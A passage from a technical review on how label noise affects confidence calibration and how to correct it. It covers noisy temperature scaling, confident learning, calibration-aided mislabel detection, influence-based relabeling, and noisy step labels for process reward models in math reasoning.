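With many classes, this amounts to dividing by 1 − e, which turns the 89.3% in the example back into 95%. Comparing each confidence group's corrected accuracy with its average confidence gives an estimate of ECE, and the fitted temperature is the one that makes these gaps smallest.

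*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* develops this idea into a procedure called noisy temperature scaling. One version assumes uniform random errors, and another uses a table of how often each class receives each wrong label. The thesis tests both on medical images, where clinicians disagree and software often extracts the labels from written reports. It also argues that calibration is more sensitive to wrong labels than training is. This is plausible because a network can average over many examples of a class, while ordinary temperature scaling directly fits the errors in its held-back labels. Khan and Misri's training software had this problem when it fitted temperatures to corrupted examples.

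The correction makes the accuracy estimate less precise, because the division that removes the bias also magnifies chance variation. Suppose 76 of 100 answers in a group match their labels, there are ten classes, and 20% of labels are wrong. The measured accuracy is 76%, with a standard error of 4.3 points. The corrected accuracy is about 95%, with a standard error of 5.5 points.

A wrong assumption about where the label errors fall does more harm. Suppose 6% of all labels are wrong, but only 2% in the group where the model is most confident. If the model is right on 95% of that group, its measured accuracy there is about 93.1%. Correcting for the overall error rate by dividing by 0.94 gives 99%, which makes a perfectly calibrated model look underconfident by 4 points. Verifying a few hundred labels, spread over high and low confidence, would show whether a single error rate is accurate enough.

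Hao and colleagues' results illustrate how wrong test labels can hide a remaining calibration error. They fitted a temperature for one ImageNet classifier on half of the labels and tested it on the other half, where expected calibration error fell from 0.262 to 0.030. A model that is right about 90% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 10 points on average, so most of the original gap was underconfidence. But both halves contain the same kinds of label error. If about 6% of the labels are wrong, the recalibrated classifier is still underconfident by roughly 6 points relative to the true classes, and testing on the second half can't detect this.

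### Using confidence to find wrong training labels

Cleaning the training labels starts with finding the wrong ones. Confident learning, the best-known method, looks for labels that conflict with a model's confident predictions:

1. **Predict each example from outside.** Train models on parts of the data, and record each example's class probabilities from models that did not train on it. A model that had memorized the example would simply return its label.
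2. **Set a threshold for each class.** Average the probability of class c over all examples that carry the label c.
3. **List the candidates.** For each example, keep every class whose probability is above that class's own threshold.
4. **Compare with the label.** If the most probable candidate differs from the label, flag the label as wrong.

Suppose the threshold is 0.70 for cats and 0.85 for dogs. A photograph labeled "dog" gets 0.75 for cat and 0.20 for dog. Only cat meets its threshold, so the method flags the label. Another photograph, labeled "cat", gets 0.80 for dog. Although this prediction is more confident than the first, it is below the threshold for dogs, so the method keeps the label.

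Separate thresholds for each class can expose one-way labeling errors that don't show up in the model's own answers. Suppose classes A and B have equally many images, 60% of the A images are labeled B, and all the B images are labeled correctly. A model that has learned these frequencies gives every A image a probability of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so it answers B. The threshold for A is 0.4. The threshold for B is 0.85, because the real B images get a probability of 1 and raise the average. B is therefore not a candidate for the A images. With a little scatter in the predictions, A is a candidate for about half of them, and the method flags the B labels among them. If every A image had been labeled B, the model would have no examples from which to learn A, and the method would not find the errors.

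Confident learning finds wrong labels using the model's confidence, which those labels have already distorted. Its class thresholds compensate for distortion that affects a whole class equally, but not for distortion that varies within a class.

Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, tested whether calibrating a model first would help detect wrong labels. They used 19 sets of text and tabular data labeled by crude rules, such as treating any film review containing the word "pleasant" as positive. In each set, between 3% and 50% of the labels were wrong. Four detectors, including confident learning, ranked the labels by how suspicious they were. The researchers removed the most suspicious examples, trained a simple classifier on the rest and measured its loss on clean test data.

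Calibration lowered the final loss significantly for all four detectors. One reason is that uncalibrated models were underconfident about rare classes, so the detectors treated correct labels for those classes as suspicious. In a set of text messages that were 90% legitimate, the five most suspicious labels before calibration were all "spam", and three of them were correct. After calibration, the top five included two spam messages that the labeling rules had marked as legitimate.

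But the calibration step used clean labels. When Chibane and colleagues calibrated on labels with the same errors as the training set, the results were better than those without calibration about as often as they were worse. They conclude that calibration helps regardless of noise, but a simpler explanation that fits their comparison is that most of the benefit came from the clean labels. The gains began with a few dozen clean labels and leveled off in the hundreds.

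The outcome measure, a loss that penalizes confident mistakes, only partly reflects self-knowledge. A lower loss could mean that the model is more accurate or that its confidence estimates are better.

Hao and colleagues compared confident learning with their own rule, which flags a label only when two calibrated models both disagree with it. On ImageNet, their rule flagged 994 labels that confident learning did not, and 66.5% of those that annotators checked were wrong. Confident learning flagged 82 that their rule did not, of which 54% were wrong. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration, because their rule also used a second model. Li and colleagues found that retraining after cleaning the labels with a gradient audit raised accuracy, but that experiment did not test confidence.

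### Relabeling to improve calibration

Adebayo and colleagues flipped training labels at random, trained new models on them, and measured each model's calibration on an unchanged test set. Flipping as few as 5% of the labels could noticeably change calibration for the smallest groups. They suggest that a small group, unlike a large one, may not have enough correct examples left for the model to learn the pattern.

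In a two-class version of CIFAR-10, where 30% of the images belonged to an artificial minority group, calibration for the majority stayed stable until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but calibration for the minority was sensitive even at low error rates. Training methods designed for noisy labels did not remove this difference. A method could therefore appear to work when judged by overall expected calibration error (ECE), even though the model's confidence was still unreliable for the minority group.

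To decide which labels to correct, Adebayo and colleagues estimated how a change to each label would affect a group's calibration error G:

influence ≈ −∇G · H⁻¹ · ∇ᵧ∇L

L is the example's loss, y is its label, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The last two factors estimate how the model's weights would shift if the label changed, and ∇G converts that shift into a change in calibration error. This avoids retraining the model once for every label. The share of flipped labels among the 50 most influential training examples was 10% to 40% higher than with other rankings. Ranking by loss worked poorly, probably because the models had already fitted many of the wrong labels.

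The team then took logistic regression models trained with 20% of the labels wrong, reversed the labels of the most influential fifth of the examples, and trained for one more pass. Calibration improved for every group, and most for the smallest. This is direct evidence that changing training labels can improve calibration, but logistic regression is one of the simplest models.

This is weaker evidence about cleaning, because the ranking selects labels whose reversal should reduce calibration error, even if those labels are correct. The accompanying proof assumes a loss with a single minimum and guarantees an improvement only on the examples that guided the selection. Those examples also need correct labels, or the method would calibrate the model to their labeling errors.

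### Labels for individual reasoning steps

For language models, the most direct comparisons of cleaner and noisier labels come from process reward models, which score each step of a written solution. Developers use these models to locate mistakes, choose among solutions and guide training. The training data for a process reward model needs a label for every step, and human labels are expensive, so most developers generate the labels automatically.

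*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Qwen team at Alibaba labeled the steps in math solutions. They collected about 500,000 math questions with known answers and had models write six to eight solutions to each. After every step, a model completed the solution eight times. The team labeled the step "correct" if at least one completion reached the known answer and "wrong" if none did.

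This procedure measures whether a model can still reach the correct answer after a step, not whether the step is valid. Suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that only 5% of completions succeed. All eight completions will fail 66% of the time, and the step will be labeled "wrong". Now suppose a step is wrong, but each completion has a 10% chance of correcting the mistake. At least one of the eight will succeed 57% of the time, and the step will be labeled "correct". Sampling more completions makes the first error less common but the second more common. With 32 completions, the correct step would be mislabeled only 19% of the time, but the wrong step would be mislabeled 97% of the time.

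*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic labels with human ones and found that some automatic labels placed the mistake too early and others too late. The early labels were concentrated on questions that the completing model seldom solved. A strong model tended to place the mistake too late on questions it usually solved, because it kept correcting the mistake.

The automatic labels are often wrong. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026; a different team from the Xie, Liu and Yao of earlier sections) tested seven completing models on steps that people had already judged. The automatic labels agreed with the human ones only 61% to 67% of the time.

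### Filtering 860,000 examples

Zhang and colleagues trained checkers with 7 billion parameters on labels from different sources. They tested them on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. Its score combines the share of faulty solutions in which the checker finds that step (a) with the share of flawless solutions that it accepts (b):

F1 = 2 · a · b / (a + b)

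They also had each checker choose the best of eight solutions by another model and measured how often the chosen answer was right.

| Source of step labels | Examples | F1 for locating errors | Accuracy of best-of-8 choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The first two rows use the same solutions, so the difference of 6.4 points comes from the labels. On the hardest problems, the checker trained on completion labels accepted only 54% of flawless solutions, compared with 95% for the one trained on the judge's labels. One would expect this if many correct steps on hard problems had been labeled "wrong".

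The team then kept only the solutions for which the completions and the judge agreed on where the first mistake was, about 40% of the 860,000. The checker trained on this smaller set located errors much better than the one trained on all the completion labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels. Its best-of-8 choices, however, barely changed.

Best-of-8 accuracy is a poor test of this ability because it measures only final answers. Many solutions reach the right answer through a wrong step, and a good checker marks them down. In the table, the three checkers rank in exactly opposite orders on the two measures. None of them beat taking the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. A developer who judged label cleaning by best-of-8 alone would have concluded that it had almost no effect.

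Besides removing errors, the filter brings in the judgment of a model with 72 billion parameters, so some of the improvement comes from knowledge passed from a larger model to a smaller one. The filter probably also favors easier problems, because two labeling methods are more likely to agree on them.

### Correcting labels without discarding them

Xie and colleagues kept all 128,000 solutions and corrected the labels in two stages. First, they used a language model to find completions that had reached the right answer by explicitly revising the step in question, and stopped counting these as evidence that the step was correct. Then they trained a checker, replaced any label that differed from the checker's score by more than a set amount, and retrained, repeating this process several times.

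| Training labels | F1 for locating errors | Accuracy of best-of-8 choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After removing self-corrections | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After repeated relabeling as well | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Cleaner labels improved the best-of-8 choices here too. The checker trained on uncorrected labels had more room to improve, since its choices were less accurate than a single answer from the solving model (72.7%). With corrected labels, the checker only matched a majority vote, at 75.8%, so it no longer made results worse but was no more useful than voting for this purpose.

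Repeated relabeling is circular in the same way as confident learning, because the checker's own confidence determines which labels change. It can average out scattered errors, but if the completing model always repaired a certain mistake without comment, the checker would learn to accept that mistake, and relabeling would leave the wrong labels in place. Xie and colleagues reduce this risk by removing many false "correct" labels before relabeling starts.

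Ding and colleagues instead adjust for the strength of the model that writes the completions. For steps just before the apparent mistake, they divide the share of successful completions by the model's success rate on the whole question, capped at 1. If 40% of the completions succeed and the model normally solves the question 50% of the time, the step gets a label of 0.8 instead of 0.4. With this method and a careful choice of questions, training on 197,000 automatically labeled examples gave an F1 of 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 for human labels.

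The paper's headline gain, from 19.9 to 59.1, reflects all of the training, not just the cleaning, because the lower figure is the original model's score when simply asked to find mistakes. For a closer comparison, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, applied the same correction to an existing set of completion labels. F1 rose only from 27.8 to 29.1 in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 21.8 to 25.9 in a 3-billion-parameter model. They used a different completing model and selected questions differently, so these small gains suggest that much of the benefit in Ding and colleagues' experiment came from its completing model and question selection.

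### A test with one-sided errors

Jia and colleagues also ran the most controlled noise experiment in this group. Their checker needs only one label per solution, for whether it contains any mistake. It predicts a probability pₜ that an error has occurred by step t, and combines these into a prediction for the whole solution:

P(error) = Σₜ wₜ · pₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ / α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ / α)

The most suspicious steps get the largest weights, and a smaller α makes the weights more unequal. Training on whole solutions can therefore still teach the checker which step is to blame.

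In practice, the label for a solution usually comes from its final answer, so flawed reasoning that ends in the right answer gets labeled "correct". To imitate this, the researchers started with 30,000 solutions that people had checked, half of them flawless. They replaced between 5% and 20% of the flawless solutions with flawed ones but kept the label "correct".

| Flawless solutions replaced | F1 for locating errors |
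|---|---|
| 0% | 64.3 |
| 5% | 62.4 |
| 10% | 62.4 |
| 15% | 62.8 |
| 20% | 62.0 |

At the highest rate, a tenth of all the labels were wrong, and the checker lost 2.4 points. Most of that loss appeared by 5%, and the figures after that are irregular and show no clear trend. Jia and colleagues reasonably call the method robust to this kind of error. Real label errors may be harder to handle, since lucky answers are more common on some problems than others, and completion labels contain errors in both directions at far higher rates.

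All of these checkers are separate models. Several start from the same base model as the one that wrote the solutions, but they are then trained specifically to check finished text, most of it by other models. They have no access to the writer's probabilities or activations at the time of writing. The experiments therefore show that cleaner labels can improve a model's ability to find mistakes in a text. They don't show whether cleaner labels would also make a model better at recognizing when its own answers may be wrong, and F1 wouldn't be enough to measure this because it counts yes-or-no verdicts.

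### Recalibration and annotator disagreement

Recalibration takes much less work than cleaning a training set. With 500 verified labels, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 1 point, which is precise enough to detect a 6-point gap and choose a temperature. Sumit and colleagues recalibrated without labels by restoring the average entropy of a calibrated starting model. But a new temperature can't correct changed answers or, in general, restore a lost ranking.

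Another option is to keep the annotators' disagreement in the labels. If seven of ten radiologists call a scan malignant and three call it benign, a cleaning procedure based on majority vote sets the target for "malignant" to 1. A soft label sets it to 0.7. Like label smoothing, this adds no false labels for the network to memorize.

Whether 0.7 is the right target depends on why the radiologists disagree. If the scan is ambiguous, and about 70% of scans that divide experts this way are malignant, the soft label teaches the correct confidence and the majority label teaches overconfidence. But if each radiologist is right 80% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and both diagnoses were equally likely beforehand, a four-vote margin for malignancy gives odds of 4⁴ to 1, or a probability of 99.6%. The soft label would then make the model badly underconfident.

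A developer can find out which case applies by checking a sample of scans against biopsies and recording how often the majority is right at each level of agreement. The developer could then use those rates as targets instead of the raw vote shares, much as Steyvers and colleagues converted the agreement among a model's sampled answers into confidence.

Zhang and colleagues' results with soft labels aren't relevant to this choice. They found that yes-or-no step labels worked better than fractional ones after filtering, but each fraction was the share of completions that succeeded. A step in a hard problem might get 0.25 even if every mathematician would accept it as valid.

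The evidence lacks the controlled comparison outlined in the first section, run on a language model with cleaned and uncleaned labels. Comparing the remedies would require two more copies of the model, one trained on the uncleaned labels with only its temperature adjusted afterward, and one trained on soft labels from several annotators. The test set would have to be larger than the one needed for recalibration. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only 25 mistakes on 500 questions, so collecting 200 mistakes for a stable AUROC would take about 4,000 questions with verified answers.
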